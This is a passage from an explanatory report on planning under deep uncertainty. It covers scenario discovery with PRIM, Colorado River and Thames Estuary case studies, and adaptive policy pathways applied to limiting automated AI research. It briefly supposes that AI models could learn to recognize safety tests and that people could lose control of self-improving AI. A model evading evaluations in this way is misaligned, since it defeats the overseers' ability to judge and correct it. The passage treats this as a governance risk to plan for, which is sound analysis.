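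The study also considers fewer ways for fast cuts to go wrong, because it uses five estimates of climate damage but only two versions of the cost of cutting emissions. Both versions come from the same economic model and differ mainly in whether removing carbon dioxide from the air can push emissions below zero from 2050 or only from 2100. A wider range of costs might make fast cuts look riskier. A study of AI could have a similar problem if it included many ways to lose control but only one estimate of the losses from delay.

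All 100 paths follow fixed schedules to 2300, whatever people learn about the climate. The study therefore can't show how much of the early effort a government could safely postpone by planning to speed up if the climate outlook worsened.

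## Finding the futures in which a policy fails

A robustness score measures how often a policy fails, but not why. A government that knows only that its plan misses its goals in a fifth of futures can do little to improve it. If it also learns that the plan fails when self-improvement is fast and the response is slow, it can work on responding faster.

Robust Decision Making gets from the score to the explanation by repeating five steps:

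1. Run every policy in every future.
2. Mark each run as a success or a failure, using the minimum levels that the parties have set.
3. Search for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Revise the policy to cope with those conditions.
5. Run the new version in the old futures, and in any others that the results have brought to mind.

The third step is scenario discovery, which Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, presents as a way to find the conditions that decision-makers should hedge against. The scenarios come from the test results, whereas in traditional scenario planning a group chooses them before testing anything. Each scenario is specific to one policy, because conditions that ruin one policy may not matter to another.

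### Searching with boxes

The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out its use for policy analysis in 2010. PRIM looks for a "box", a set of ranges for a few quantities within which the policy fails in most runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government plans to limit automated AI research once software is twice as efficient as it was at full automation. The plan fails if software becomes eight times as efficient before the limits take effect. Analysts test the plan in 1,000 futures. They vary the returns to software research (r) from 0.5 to 2, the response time (the delay between the trigger and the limits taking effect) from 2 to 12 months, and the length of the first doubling in efficiency from 5 to 7 months. The plan fails in 200 of these futures.

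PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 runs. The computer tries cutting off different thin slices, such as the 5 percent of runs with the lowest r, the 5 percent with the highest r, or the 5 percent with the shortest response times. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the process with the smaller box. The method is called patient because the slices are thin, so one poor cut removes only a few runs.

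Analysts judge the resulting boxes mainly by two numbers:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

The table shows some of the boxes along the way in the invented example.

| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| r above 1.1 | 600 | 192 | 96% | 32% |
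| r above 1.1, response over 6 months | 360 | 192 | 96% | 53% |
| r above 1.1, response over 9 months | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and first doubling under 5.5 months | 45 | 44 | 22% | 98% |

The early cuts remove hundreds of successes and only eight failures, so they barely reduce coverage. After that, raising density means giving up more coverage. Nearly all the runs in the last box fail, but it contains less than a quarter of all failures. There is no formula for choosing the best box, so a person has to decide. Most people would probably choose the box of 180 runs, which is defined by two conditions and contains three-quarters of all failures. Five in six of its runs fail.

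Two more stages follow, which Uncertain Futures, an online guide to planning methods, calls pasting and covering. In pasting, the computer tries moving each edge of the chosen box outwards again, in case an earlier cut went too far. In covering, it sets aside the 180 runs in the box and searches for a second box among the other 820, which contain the remaining 50 failures. A second box would point to a different way for the plan to fail.

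Some conditions end up in a box by chance. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source package EMA Workbench, uses Bryant and Lempert's data on US renewable energy to show how analysts check for this. The data contain 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. PRIM's purest box held 45 runs, all cases of interest, but it needed six conditions and covered only 51 percent of the cases of interest. A looser box with four conditions held 87 runs, 67 of them cases of interest.

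One of those four conditions, on the cost of making fuel from plant fibre, failed a statistical test because a cut that good would occur by chance about 16 percent of the time. Without it, the box grew to 95 runs, 68 of them cases, for a coverage of 76 percent and a density of 72 percent. The three remaining conditions make sense together, since they describe futures in which biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and buyers barely cut back when prices rise. The discarded condition had appeared in nine of ten repeat searches on random samples of the runs, so the two checks gave conflicting results. A search for a second box found nothing good enough, which left about a quarter of the cases unexplained.

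### What a box leaves out

A box is a rough description of where a policy fails, because real boundaries are rarely square. The growth equation shows this for the invented plan. If the first doubling takes six months and computing power is no obstacle, the government has this long to respond:

| r | Time from the trigger until software is eight times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.1 months |
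| 1.5 | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 7.2 months |

The boundary between success and failure is therefore a curve on a graph of r against response time, and the box cuts across it. The box includes futures in which the plan succeeds, where r is 1.2 and the response takes nine and a half months, and leaves out futures in which it fails, where r is 2 and the response takes eight months.

Some versions of PRIM first rotate the axes, so that an edge of the box can follow a sloping boundary. This can improve coverage and density, but each condition becomes a limit on a weighted sum of several quantities, which is hard to explain to a minister. A compromise is to mix only quantities of a similar kind.

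Analysts can also use classification trees, which split the runs in two at the most informative value of one quantity and then split each part again. On the renewable energy data, the best box from a tree had 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density, worse than PRIM on both. Adding the tree's second-best box raised coverage to 83 percent but lowered density to 57 percent.

*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists three weaknesses of PRIM: it tends to fit noise in the data, it can settle on a box that is better than similar boxes but not the best overall, and it explores only some of the possible trade-offs between coverage and density. One remedy is to run PRIM separately on every combination of the important quantities and keep each box that no other box beats on all the criteria.

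Density also depends on how the analysts spread their runs inside the box, just as the share of runs ending in an explosion depended on how they sampled r. The 83 percent in the invented example is easy to misread as a forecast, but it doesn't mean that the plan has an 83 percent chance of failing when both conditions hold.

### Revising the plan and running it again

The government in the example can't choose r, but it can shorten the response time. Suppose it passes the necessary laws in advance, so that the limits always take effect within six months. Software doesn't become eight times as efficient that quickly in any of the 1,000 futures, so the revised plan succeeds in all of them.

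A perfect score should make the analysts doubt their choice of futures. They assumed that the first doubling would take at least five months, whereas Forethought guessed a month or two. If it takes one month, software becomes eight times as efficient two months after the trigger when r is 1, and about five weeks after it when r is 2. A six-month response is far too slow in both cases. The first search couldn't reveal this weakness because none of its futures included such a fast doubling. Speeding up the response further may not be enough, and the government might need an earlier trigger or limits that are already in force.

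### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, as well as farms, 22 Native American tribes and part of Mexico. A 1922 agreement and a later treaty entitle the states and Mexico to 16.5 million acre-feet of water a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The river's natural flow averaged only 11.8 million acre-feet a year between 2012 and 2021.

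Planners have stress-tested the river's management twice. The first time was a 2012 study by the seven states and the federal government, with RAND's help. The second was for the rules that will govern the main reservoirs after 2026, and the US Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the method. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.)

For the 2012 study, analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. A main goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the lake was liable to fall below that if long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so even people who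 doubted climate change had reason to worry. A second goal, for the water passing from the upper states to the lower ones, was missed under declines in flow that appeared only in climate projections.

The participants then put together four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each portfolio added measures as reservoir levels or recent flows fell.

| Portfolio | What it contained | Result when supply declined |
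|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Every measure in the next two | Among the fewest years with Lake Mead critically low; $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year |
| Reliability | Measures chosen to secure supply | About as good as the inclusive portfolio, at a similar cost |
| Environment | Measures chosen for environmental performance | More years with the lake critically low; $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year |
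| Common options | Only measures in both of the previous two | Lower costs, but less protection |

According to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming* (2012), urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination were among the options that consistently helped. But none of the options studied was enough in the driest futures. Follow-up work found that if planners thought a severe decline in supply had about a 30 percent chance of happening, they would probably need more drastic options, such as new pricing and water markets. The states and the federal government went ahead with the least-regret measures and left the larger choice open.

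In the second round, the Bureau used fewer futures but examined many more effects. It tested each option for running the reservoirs in 1,200 futures lasting until 2060, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. It carried out more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects, including electricity, fish and air quality.

The Bureau gave up some accuracy to make the results easy to read. It had 15 ways of summarizing a sequence of flows, such as the driest single year or the wettest decade, and it ran PRIM on each one separately instead of looking for combinations. For each summary, it chose the cut-off that brought the share of successes among futures on the safe side as close as possible to 90 percent, which is the density calculation applied to successes. The Bureau then kept the summary that best predicted failure across all the options.

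Under an option called Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to drop below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. That level is only ten feet above the lowest at which the lake's dam can generate power. In the driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, the river averaged slightly less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. A repeat of that decade would be enough to cause the problem, so people can use this single number to see the risk without agreeing on a climate forecast.

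Callihan (2026) reports in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* that the analysis kept its 400 flow sequences in the final version of the environmental study. The US Department of the Interior (2026), in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, announced the decision of August 21, 2026, a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations but sets detailed guidelines for only the first two years. Short-term rules within a longer framework suit a river whose flow nobody can forecast. But the states' failure to agree on a deal before the draft came out may explain the choice just as well.

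### The closest study of AI

The nearest published equivalent for AI is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report that uses Robust Decision Making to examine how governments could keep growth high without making inequality much worse. Its model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. A government can encourage or discourage each.

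Sytsma tested 81 combinations of these incentives in thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. Sytsma measured yearly growth in income and inequality, regret, and robustness, defined here as how often a combination achieves the desired outcome.

All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. The right policy on horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. Many packages could produce moderate growth, but the more growth Sytsma required, the fewer combinations of policy and technology could produce it. The report suggests strongly encouraging vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation, at least if the aim is to keep growth near its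 historical pattern and limit inequality.

This is an encouraging demonstration of the method, because people with different objectives could support one part of the policy immediately, and their disagreement about the rest depended largely on two quantities that economists can study. But the report describes its robustness measure as a probability, so the objection about hidden probabilities applies here too.

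The findings don't carry over to recursive self-improvement because the study measures success by income and inequality. A future in which people lose control of AI could count as a success if incomes rose first. The most robust recommendation, a subsidy for vertical automation, might even be dangerous. Vertical automation includes AI that already does some AI research getting better at it, so the subsidy could strengthen the feedback loop that a government wants to slow.

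*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a second RAND report by the same economist, is closer to the subject of recursive self-improvement. It compares a world that limits AI to tools with one that allows autonomous, self-replicating agents. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster each year on average and ended up about 3.6 times as large. In a regression tree, a relative of the classification trees described above, the two best predictors of the size of the gap were how much computing power it takes to run an agent and how much the economy invests in computing power.

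The agent scenario assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and alignment (making AI do what people intend). It therefore can't show when agents would be too dangerous, but it helps estimate how large the benefits of giving them up would need to be. Sytsma estimates that giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. If losing control of AI would cost 100 years of GDP, an invented figure, giving up agents would break even by lowering the chance of that loss by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

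### Proposals for AI governance

Most proposals to use these tools on AI governance have come from online forums. One forum post suggests building an agent-based model, in which simulated governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would find the futures in which existing policies do worst, have a computer search for policies that do well there, and then test those policies in tens of thousands of other futures. The post sketches models of fairness and of existential risk but doesn't build either.

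The 2026 proposal whose author had found no exploratory modelling in the field is more practical. It suggests that someone experienced in both AI governance and modelling write an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or set up a consultancy to adapt it for them. Its main example is a Chinese move against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The proposal lists three forms the move could take and four possible outcomes for the chip factories, from deliberate destruction to capture intact. That makes 12 combinations, before considering whether the United States has stockpiled chips or whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

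Software is no longer much of an obstacle. EMA Workbench can do the sampling, run the model and search for boxes, and it works with any model an analyst can connect to it. The growth equation takes only a few lines of code. An analyst could use it now to test the proposed limits on AI research, although the results would concern only the speed of progress.

Getting people to use the results is likely to take longer. In 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation held six training webinars for states, tribes and other interested parties, then three to six meetings on each of 17 subjects to decide what would count as failure. It also built a website where people could design and test their own rules for the river. By November 2025 the site's 791 registered users had created 356 strategies, and the site had played a major part in shaping one of the official options. The 2026 proposal describes the same difficulty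 for AI and says most think tanks probably lack the capacity to take part.

### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test that takes much less work and needs no model. Anyone with a proposal writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. If no such story seems possible, the proposal has a serious problem. Being able to write one isn't enough to justify the policy.

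The project's staff found a gap in their own plan this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, they realized that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they recommended doing first.

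Another of the project's examples is a law making AI companies liable for harm. In the scenario, a company is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it doesn't know whether it can trust the system. Liability may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it has little effect on the choice the company now faces. A supporter could reply that the law is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The project accepts this and suggests that supporters describe the future in which the law matters, then ask how likely that future is.

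Simulations and written stories tend to find different problems. A simulation can't show that a plan needs inspection technology unless somebody has put inspections in the model. A writer might notice this quickly, but would struggle to find that a plan starts failing when r passes 1.1 and the response takes more than nine months. A story also follows only one path. The AI Futures Project warns that writers can become attached to that path, and that events seem more likely once someone has imagined them in detail. One reader objected that real leaders don't always follow their incentives, so a story in which everyone behaves sensibly could be misleading.

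Writing several scenarios makes people less attached to any one of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with two endings each, so policymakers can test a proposal against ten outcomes, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Each scenario starts with a list of the assumptions readers would have to accept to believe it.

The scenario called "Plateau" shows why the pairs of endings are useful. Progress slows as developers run out of good data, and a leading company bets on one last, enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors withdraw, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the second, it works well enough to revive the race. A competitor publishes a similar model with safeguards, and outsiders remove them within months. Criminals use the altered model to attack businesses and local governments,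 and the United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of the largest models. Letting companies publish their models therefore works well in the first ending and badly in the second. Both endings come from the slowest of the five scenarios, so a test that treated slow progress as safe would miss the policy's failure.

Written scenarios also age quickly. In "Plateau", progress levels off during 2026, whereas Anthropic's figures from that year show it speeding up. An analyst can change a range in a model and rerun it, but a writer has to rework the plot. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations recommends combining scenario exercises with specific numerical projections. Analysts could do this by finding a box through simulation and then writing a story set inside it. For the invented plan, a writer would have to explain what AI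 companies do during the nine months before the limits take effect. They might rush to finish their most ambitious research, which would make the plan fail sooner than it does in the model. The analysts could then add that reaction to the model.

### When the test itself is wrong

A stress test can't reveal an error that all its simulated futures share. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts and water managers said the flow estimates in the draft Colorado River plan didn't account for future scarcity caused by climate change. The Bureau says its futures include conditions outside the historical record. If the critics are right, every option's score is too high, and running more futures of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

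This criticism applies less to the cut-offs than to the scores. Someone who expects a drier river can still use the finding that Lake Powell is in danger below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. But if the model of the reservoirs were wrong, the cut-off would be wrong too. That risk is greater for models of self-improvement, since nobody can check them against a century of measurements. Analysts can at least run the same policy through models with different structures, such as one based on the growth equation and another in which some research tasks always need people. If both produce similar boxes, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of one model's equations.

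A box can also be accurate but too complicated to use. The six-condition box in the renewable energy data had a density of 100 percent, but few officials could remember six conditions, let alone watch for them. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to test whether people understand such results. A simpler check is to ask someone outside the team to explain in a sentence why the policy fails inside the box. If they can't, the analysts should probably accept a lower density to get fewer conditions.

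Organizations that rely on the same model will share its mistakes. The 2026 proposal points out that think tanks working separately tend to fail in different ways, so some may be ready for a shock that surprises the others. With a common model, they could all be unprepared at once. If the model is public, AI companies could also run it to predict what safety groups will recommend, and lobby officials first. The proposal says the benefits of a common model outweigh the risk of shared mistakes, particularly if the organizations coordinate.

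A shared model helped on the Colorado River because people with opposing interests could test their ideas on it. AI researchers still disagree about the basic equations, so organizations could instead each build their own model but share their lists of futures and their definitions of failure. If a policy passed in one model and failed in another, they would know which assumptions to examine.

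## Building a plan that changes as events unfold

Scenario discovery shows planners the conditions under which a plan fails, but not how to respond. Fixing every weakness immediately would be very expensive, and some of the fixes would guard against events that never happen. Planners can instead fix a few weaknesses now, prepare fixes for the rest, and use those only if events require it. Dynamic Adaptive Planning does this for a single plan. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways compares several sequences of actions and identifies the conditions under which each action would stop working.

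### One plan and its weak points

Walker, Rahman and Cave introduced Dynamic Adaptive Planning in 2001. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe a later version, which they call Adaptive Policymaking, in five steps:

1. Planners define success and list their constraints and options.
2. They choose a basic plan and write down the conditions it needs to succeed.
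3. They look for ways the plan could go wrong, and for opportunities, and add actions to take at the start.
4. They choose signposts to watch and set a trigger for each.
5. They prepare a response to each trigger.

The planners then carry out the first actions and start monitoring, but hold the prepared responses back until a trigger occurs.

Suppose a government's basic plan is to make AI companies report how much of their research is done by AI, and to have outsiders test the models that do this research. The method has eight types of action, four for the start and four for later. The examples here are invented.

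| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating (start) | Reduce a likely harm | Protect employees who reveal that a company's reports are false |
| Hedging (start) | Reduce or spread an uncertain harm | Develop ways to check what data centres are doing, in case testing stops being enough |
| Seizing (start) | Take a likely opportunity | Recruit testers from among the AI workers who have asked for pacing tools |
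| Shaping (start) | Make success more likely | Persuade other governments to adopt the same reporting rules |
| Defensive (on a trigger) | Protect the plan without changing it | Audit a company whose reports don't match its electricity use |
| Corrective (on a trigger) | Adjust the plan | Test models during training as well as after it |
| Capitalizing (on a trigger) | Use an opportunity to improve the plan | Share the work with an ally that has started its own tests |
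| Reassessment (on a trigger) | Start again because a basic assumption has failed | Rethink the plan if dangerous research turns out to need very few chips |

Haasnoot and colleagues think the method leaves too much to the planner. It gives no clear guidance on how to find a plan's weak points or how to order the actions. It also doesn't help planners decide whether to hedge against a problem now or wait and respond if it appears.

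### Tipping points and pathways

When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, officials in the Netherlands had to update every plan based on the old ones. Dutch researchers wanted plans that would remain usable after the next forecast, so they asked how far the sea could rise before a policy stopped meeting its goals, rather than how high it would be in 2050.

A policy's adaptation tipping point is the amount of change beyond which the policy no longer meets its goals. If a dike can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, a new forecast changes the date when the dike is expected to become inadequate, but the tipping point is still one metre. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the policy's sell-by date and say it only has to be roughly right. An estimate of 50 years, and certainly between 40 and 60, is enough.

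Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways combines these tipping points with the monitoring and prepared responses of the older method. Planners define success, then run the current policy through many scenarios to see when it starts to fail. They list possible actions, estimate each one's tipping point and discard those that don't help. They then join the remaining actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one can no longer meet the goals. They select perhaps two to four pathways that suit people with different outlooks, and add signposts and triggers. The plan sets out what to do now, what to prepare and what can wait.

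The pathways map looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show where planners can switch to another action. In one example from the 2013 paper, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D work for the whole century in every scenario, and Action C does so in every scenario except one. Action B lasts only about five years, after which planners have to switch again. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes.

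Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They estimated that current management would be adequate for about 30 years, and that improvements could add another ten. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it, so that water still drains out by gravity, or use large pumps to keep the lake at a fixed level. Choosing pumps and a fixed level would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts, which planners could easily miss if they studied floods and droughts separately. The trial relied on many simplifying assumptions, so it illustrates the method but tests it only tentatively.

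### Adding Robust Decision Making

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applies both methods to an imaginary Dutch river and concludes that they complement each other. Robust Decision Making finds a plan's weaknesses, and pathways offer one way to repair them, by changing the policy as the dangerous conditions approach. For the pathways method, the study used a computer to search a very large number of possible plans. Robust Decision Making stress-tests a few candidates, which takes less computing power but explores the possible plans less thoroughly.

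Kwakkel and colleagues also describe an earlier rule from Hamarat and others for deciding which weaknesses to fix immediately. If an uncertain factor appears in every box where the plan fails, planners should deal with it from the start. If it appears in only one box, they can watch it and prepare a response.

The invented plan to limit automated AI research already has one box, in which the returns to software research (r) are above 1.1 and the response takes more than nine months. Suppose a second search finds another, in which the first doubling takes only a month and the response takes more than five weeks. A slow response appears in both boxes, so the government should speed it up now. It could monitor r and the doubling time instead, if monitoring would give enough warning.

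### The Thames Estuary

London has one of the best-known adaptive plans, Thames Estuary 2100. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. By the agency's count, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, closes to keep storm tides out of the city. Walls and embankments protect the areas downstream, and lower walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides.

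*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds for the upgrades, each of which has to be finished before its threshold is reached. Two of the thresholds are water levels that the river has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching in any year. The dates in the table come from *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Upgrade | Threshold | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline now |
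|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences by 30 to 60 cm | The 0.1 percent level at Southend passes 5.24 metres | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences by about 50 cm | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres | The 0.1 percent level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | 2070 | 2070 |
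| Raise upstream defences by another 50 cm | The barrier again closes 50 times a year | 2100 | 2090 |

Closures are limited because engineers need time to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the barrier open on more high tides. If projections of sea-level rise change, the deadlines move but the required heights stay the same.

The agency has seven options for the barrier, including improving the present one, adding areas that store floodwater, and building a new barrier further downstream. It plans to choose by 2040 so that the new system is working by 2070. Until then, it needs rights to enough land for all of them. It has marked out areas of interest at the two possible downstream sites, covering four and seven square kilometres, and wants to secure the land by 2050. Whatever it chooses, it expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120,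 but it can't justify the cost yet.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials monitor the Thames estuary every five years and update the plan every ten. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise had accelerated and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster. Under the higher climate scenario, the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

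The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes that followed. The agency brought the first upstream deadline forward by 15 years. It also moved the deadline for choosing a barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave time for planning and approval, and increased the planning time for downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. The first plan had therefore underestimated how soon some of the work would be necessary and how long people take to prepare. The agency had originally favoured two of the barrier options, but it decided to keep them all open because the alternatives had become so close in costs and benefits.

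The current dates may also be too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new one could take 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. If it does take 30 years, work on a barrier for 2060 would have to start by 2030, ten years before the deadline for choosing one, and work on a barrier for 2050 should have started by 2020. The report also included a forecast that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035, which is 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due. The agency said it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

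Monitoring worked as its designers intended, revealing the problem decades before the barrier was due to become inadequate. It is harder to say whether London is safer than it would have been with a fixed plan, because the city can't follow both plans at once. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier argument by James Dewar and others that watching one plan over time can't prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

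### A pathways table for automated AI research

Nobody has published a pathways map for recursive self-improvement. The table below illustrates what one might contain, with five possible actions and conditions based on what AI can do instead of on dates.

| Action | What it needs first | When it stops being enough | What it leaves open | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by companies | Agreed definitions, and officials who can interpret the reports | Companies' own figures no longer show whether their internal models are dangerous | Every other action | Some trade secrets |
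| Independent evaluation | Access to unreleased models | Models change faster than outsiders can test them, or learn to recognize the tests | Every other action, including continuing at full speed | Little, unless officials treat a passed test as proof of safety |
| Verification technology | Years of engineering, and rivals willing to accept inspection | Dangerous research can run on chips that nobody monitors | Slowdowns and halts that rivals can check | Some privacy for companies and governments |
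| Moving computing power from AI research to other uses | Legal powers, and a way to tell research from other work | The remaining research still outpaces work on safety | A return to full speed, or a halt | Part of the lead over anyone who doesn't slow down |
| A halt | Powers to stop research, checks on rivals, and conditions for restarting | A secret project comes close to success, or ordinary computers become sufficient | A restart, as long as the staff and chips remain | Benefits that people would have had sooner, and perhaps public support for a second halt |

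Only the last two actions directly slow anything down. Verification technology serves much the same purpose as the land beside the Thames, because governments pay for it early to make a later action possible. It belongs on the map alongside the other actions rather than as a stage between evaluation and a slowdown.

If self-improvement stalls, a government might rely on disclosure and evaluation for decades. If progress is steady, the government might later move some computing power out of research but take no stronger measures. If progress is explosive, the government might have to go straight from evaluation to a halt, and rivals are unlikely to join a halt unless they can already check on one another.

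Starting with the mildest action assumes there will be time to reach the stricter ones. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would start near the bottom of the table, by halting dangerous advances. Governments could then relax the restrictions as safety science improved. This approach gives up more if the danger never arrives, but a late decision would prolong a restriction instead of leaving people unprotected.

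The growth equation can turn conditions like these into sell-by dates. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months and there is no shortage of chips for experiments. Suppose also that evaluation stops being enough when software is four times as efficient as at full automation. The government then moves half the computing power used for AI research to other work, which halves the speed of progress in this model. This measure stops being enough when software is 16 times as efficient as at full automation.

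| Months after full automation | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation stops being enough | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Moving half the computing power stops being enough | 20 | 36 | 162 |
| Software would reach the same point without the move | 15 | 24 | 90 |

The first date varies by only eight months, so a government could see, without settling the value of r, that it needs the ability to move computing power by about ten months after full automation. The second date varies by almost 12 years. If r is 2, the government has only another ten months to prepare a halt.

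The bottom two rows also show a weakness in this way of slowing research. Moving the computing power gains six years in the fizzle but only five months in the explosion, where people need the time most. A pathways map should therefore show a very short line for this action in the explosion, even if its line in the fizzle runs for more than a decade.

### Where rising seas are a poor guide

The most obvious difference between the Thames and AI research is speed. The Environment Agency monitors its indicators every five years and allows 30 years between choosing a barrier and relying on it. In the invented explosion, both tipping points pass within 20 months. Progress could also be less smooth than the equation suggests. Sea level rises gradually, but a company can finish training a model far more capable than the last one, so a government might pass two tipping points at once.

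Thames planners who miss a tipping point would also probably have time to act. When the 0.1 percent water level passes a threshold, protection has fallen below their standard, but London probably won't flood that year, so finishing a wall a year late means a year of greater risk. With AI, people might lose control in the year after a missed tipping point, and no later action on the map would then be available. A rough sell-by date, which is good enough for a dike, could therefore be dangerous for a limit on AI research.

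The population in the area covered by the Thames plan grew by 14 percent between 2012 and 2022, so a flood there could now affect more people, but this growth does not affect the tides. AI developers, however, can change the danger itself by how they react to a plan. They might rush to finish projects before the limits apply, describe research as customer service, or move it to a country with looser rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* calls such problems "reactive" risks and recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it. Better defences against cyberattacks would fit that advice, but coping only helps with harms from which people can recover.

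Supporters of adaptive planning have good replies to some of these objections, one of which is to act earlier. If the government in the example moved the computing power when software had doubled in efficiency, instead of quadrupled, it would act after six months in all three futures. That is about four months sooner in the explosion and a year sooner in the fizzle, where people who were in no danger would have an extra year of slower progress. Whether the four months are worth that year depends on how bad the explosion would be, which people can discuss without agreeing on how likely it is.

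Governments can also prepare options now so that they can respond faster when a trigger comes. They can pass laws that take effect only at a trigger, fund verification research and train inspectors, much as the Environment Agency plans to secure land before it knows where a barrier will go. But the history of the Thames plan shows that the first estimate of how much preparation an option needs can be unreliable, even when the engineers have built a barrier before. Estimates for an international halt may be even less reliable, because nobody has built a verification system for AI research on the scale it would require.

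A third reply is to define tipping points by capability, as in the table. Like the heights in the Thames plan, these tipping points stay fixed when the forecast changes, so people who expect an intelligence explosion in two years and people who expect it in twenty can accept the same ones. But this approach doesn't add time between one tipping point and the next, and it works only if someone can measure the capability before it matters.

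These replies make adaptive planning usable for AI, but they move more of the work into the basic plan. Water planners can leave most of the expensive work until later because they have decades of warning and a second chance if they are slightly late. A government facing fast self-improvement may have neither. Its basic plan has to include anything that would take longer to prepare than the warning would last, as well as protection against irreversible losses. The adaptive part is then mainly how strict the limits are and how long they last.

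### What flexibility costs

Keeping options open is expensive even when planners never use them. Land in the Thames Estuary is in high demand, and the agency needs rights to several sites although it will build on only some of them. The IET, a professional body for engineers, estimated that the whole plan would cost £16 billion and reported a gap in the plan's funding. A government might likewise pay for inspectors and chip-monitoring equipment to verify an AI slowdown agreement that never happens. Unless planners are certain that AI progress will stall, this spending is more like an insurance premium than waste.

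Flexibility can also become an excuse for not choosing. The Environment Agency reasonably kept all its barrier options open while their costs were similar. But if construction takes 30 years, every year of further study uses up time that the builders may need. A plan should therefore give the last date for choosing each option, and planners should treat missing that date as a decision to give the option up.

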